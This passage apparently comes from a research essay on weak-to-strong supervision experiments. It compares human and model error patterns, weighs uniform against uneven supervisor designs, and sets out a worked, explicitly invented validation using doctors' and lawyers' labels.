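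People and models made broadly similar types of mistake. Both most often applied the right kind of rule to the wrong feature, such as picking the rightmost shape instead of the rarest one. LeGris and colleagues searched for short programs that reproduced the wrong answers, and trained classifiers to tell from these programs whether a person or a model had made the mistake. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifiers scored 0.68 to 0.77 for the configurations that were less accurate than people. For the two that were more accurate, they scored 0.57 to 0.63, not reliably better than guessing. The weaker configurations therefore made less human-like mistakes, which is a difficulty for a method that uses weak models to represent people. The test covered only 56 puzzles, and only mistakes that the search could reproduce.

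Studdiford and Lupyan got more encouraging results when they gave their everyday scenarios to 142 people and 46 language models. People averaged 71% accuracy. The model that resembled them most, a Google model with 12 billion parameters, scored 61%, and its results across 22 combinations of topic and question format correlated with theirs at 0.89. The most accurate models scored around 90% and resembled people less, because they avoided common human mistakes. A weak-to-strong experiment needs this kind of pairing, with a medium-sized supervisor that makes human-like errors and a strong student that doesn't.

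The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The 0.89 correlation is for the best match among 46 models, and averaging over whole categories removes most of the disagreement about single questions. On a later set of nearly identical scenarios, the question-by-question correlation between people and the same model was 0.40, not far above the figures for the puzzles. People and models seem to find the same kinds of question hard, but they agree much less about individual questions.

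How much a supervisor can teach depends on which questions it gets right, as well as how many. Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate in a domain and the strong ceiling model is 80% accurate. If their error consistency is 0.5, the supervisor is right and the ceiling model wrong on 4.5% of questions. If it is 0.2, that share rises to 10.2%. If people's errors overlap with the student's less than small models' errors do, using a small model that is as accurate as people would lead researchers to underestimate what people could teach.

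Researchers can correct for this by having people label some of the test items, measuring the error consistency between those people and the ceiling model, and choosing a small model that matches the people in both accuracy and error consistency with the ceiling model. Even with 400 items, they could distinguish an error consistency of 0.2 from one of 0.5, but not much finer differences.

### The case for keeping the gap uniform

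All these repairs give researchers more choices. With three possible strong domains, three sizes of lead and four ways of creating it, there are 36 possible designs. A researcher who tried all of them would have an 84% chance of finding at least one result with p < 0.05 even if unevenness had no effect, assuming the tests were independent. Uniform experiments involve far fewer such choices, and their results are roughly comparable because different groups have used the same public datasets. Until uneven experiments have a shared test bed too, researchers should fix the profile in advance and publish every profile they tried.

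The uniform gap may also fit the future better. If AI systems come to outperform people at everything relevant to a task, a supervisor that is weaker across the board will be more realistic, and an uneven profile copied from 2026 will be outdated. The history of ARC-AGI-3 makes this easy to imagine. The argument is weaker where people's advantage is private information or knowledge of their own wishes, because greater AI ability doesn't remove that advantage. Developers also have to choose their training methods now, while the gap is still uneven.

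To limit costs, researchers could compare many methods with uniform supervisors and test only the best few with uneven ones. But the first stage might eliminate the wrong methods. In the previous section's invented comparison, the best method looked no better than one that ignored the supervisor when both were tested under the matched control. Researchers should therefore keep every method that scores near the top in the first stage, even if its extra complexity seems to bring no benefit.

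### Testing the stand-in against people

Researchers can directly test whether an uneven model supervisor is a good substitute for people by checking whether results obtained with it predict the results with human supervisors on the same tasks. It should also predict them better than a uniform supervisor does, since otherwise there is no benefit to the extra work of making the supervisor uneven.

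The crossed design with doctors and lawyers would provide the human results. Suppose that the doctors are 85% accurate in medicine and 60% in law. The researcher trains a small model until it has the same two scores, and another until it scores 72.5% in both. She trains students under each with two methods, plain training and the confidence term, and publishes the scores as predictions. Only then does she train students on the doctors' labels. The results might look like this, with the student's score in medicine first and in law second:

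| Training method | Uniform model supervisor | Uneven model supervisor | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 73 / 73 | 79 / 66 | 78 / 68 |
| Confidence term | 74 / 74 | 76 / 70 | 74 / 71 |

In this invented example, the uneven supervisor's predictions are off by 1.5 points on average and the uniform supervisor's by 3.25. Predicting which method is better matters more than the average error. With the doctors' labels, plain training is better in medicine and the confidence term is better in law. The uneven supervisor predicts both correctly, while the uniform one predicts that the confidence term is better in both domains, which is wrong for medicine.

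One success would not validate the whole approach, because doctors and lawyers differ from engineers, and two methods can come out in the right order by luck. The researcher would want to test several professions and at least five or six methods. If the model supervisor has the right scores but predicts the wrong order of methods, the researcher can replace its errors with random ones, or with mistakes that doctors made, and see which change corrects the prediction.

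The human labels are the expensive part, but they don't depend on which student she uses, so she can keep them private and reuse them with every new generation of models. Each time, she would measure the strong ceiling again on the same questions to see how much of the doctors' lead is left, and check whether results with the small supervisor still predict results with the doctors' labels.
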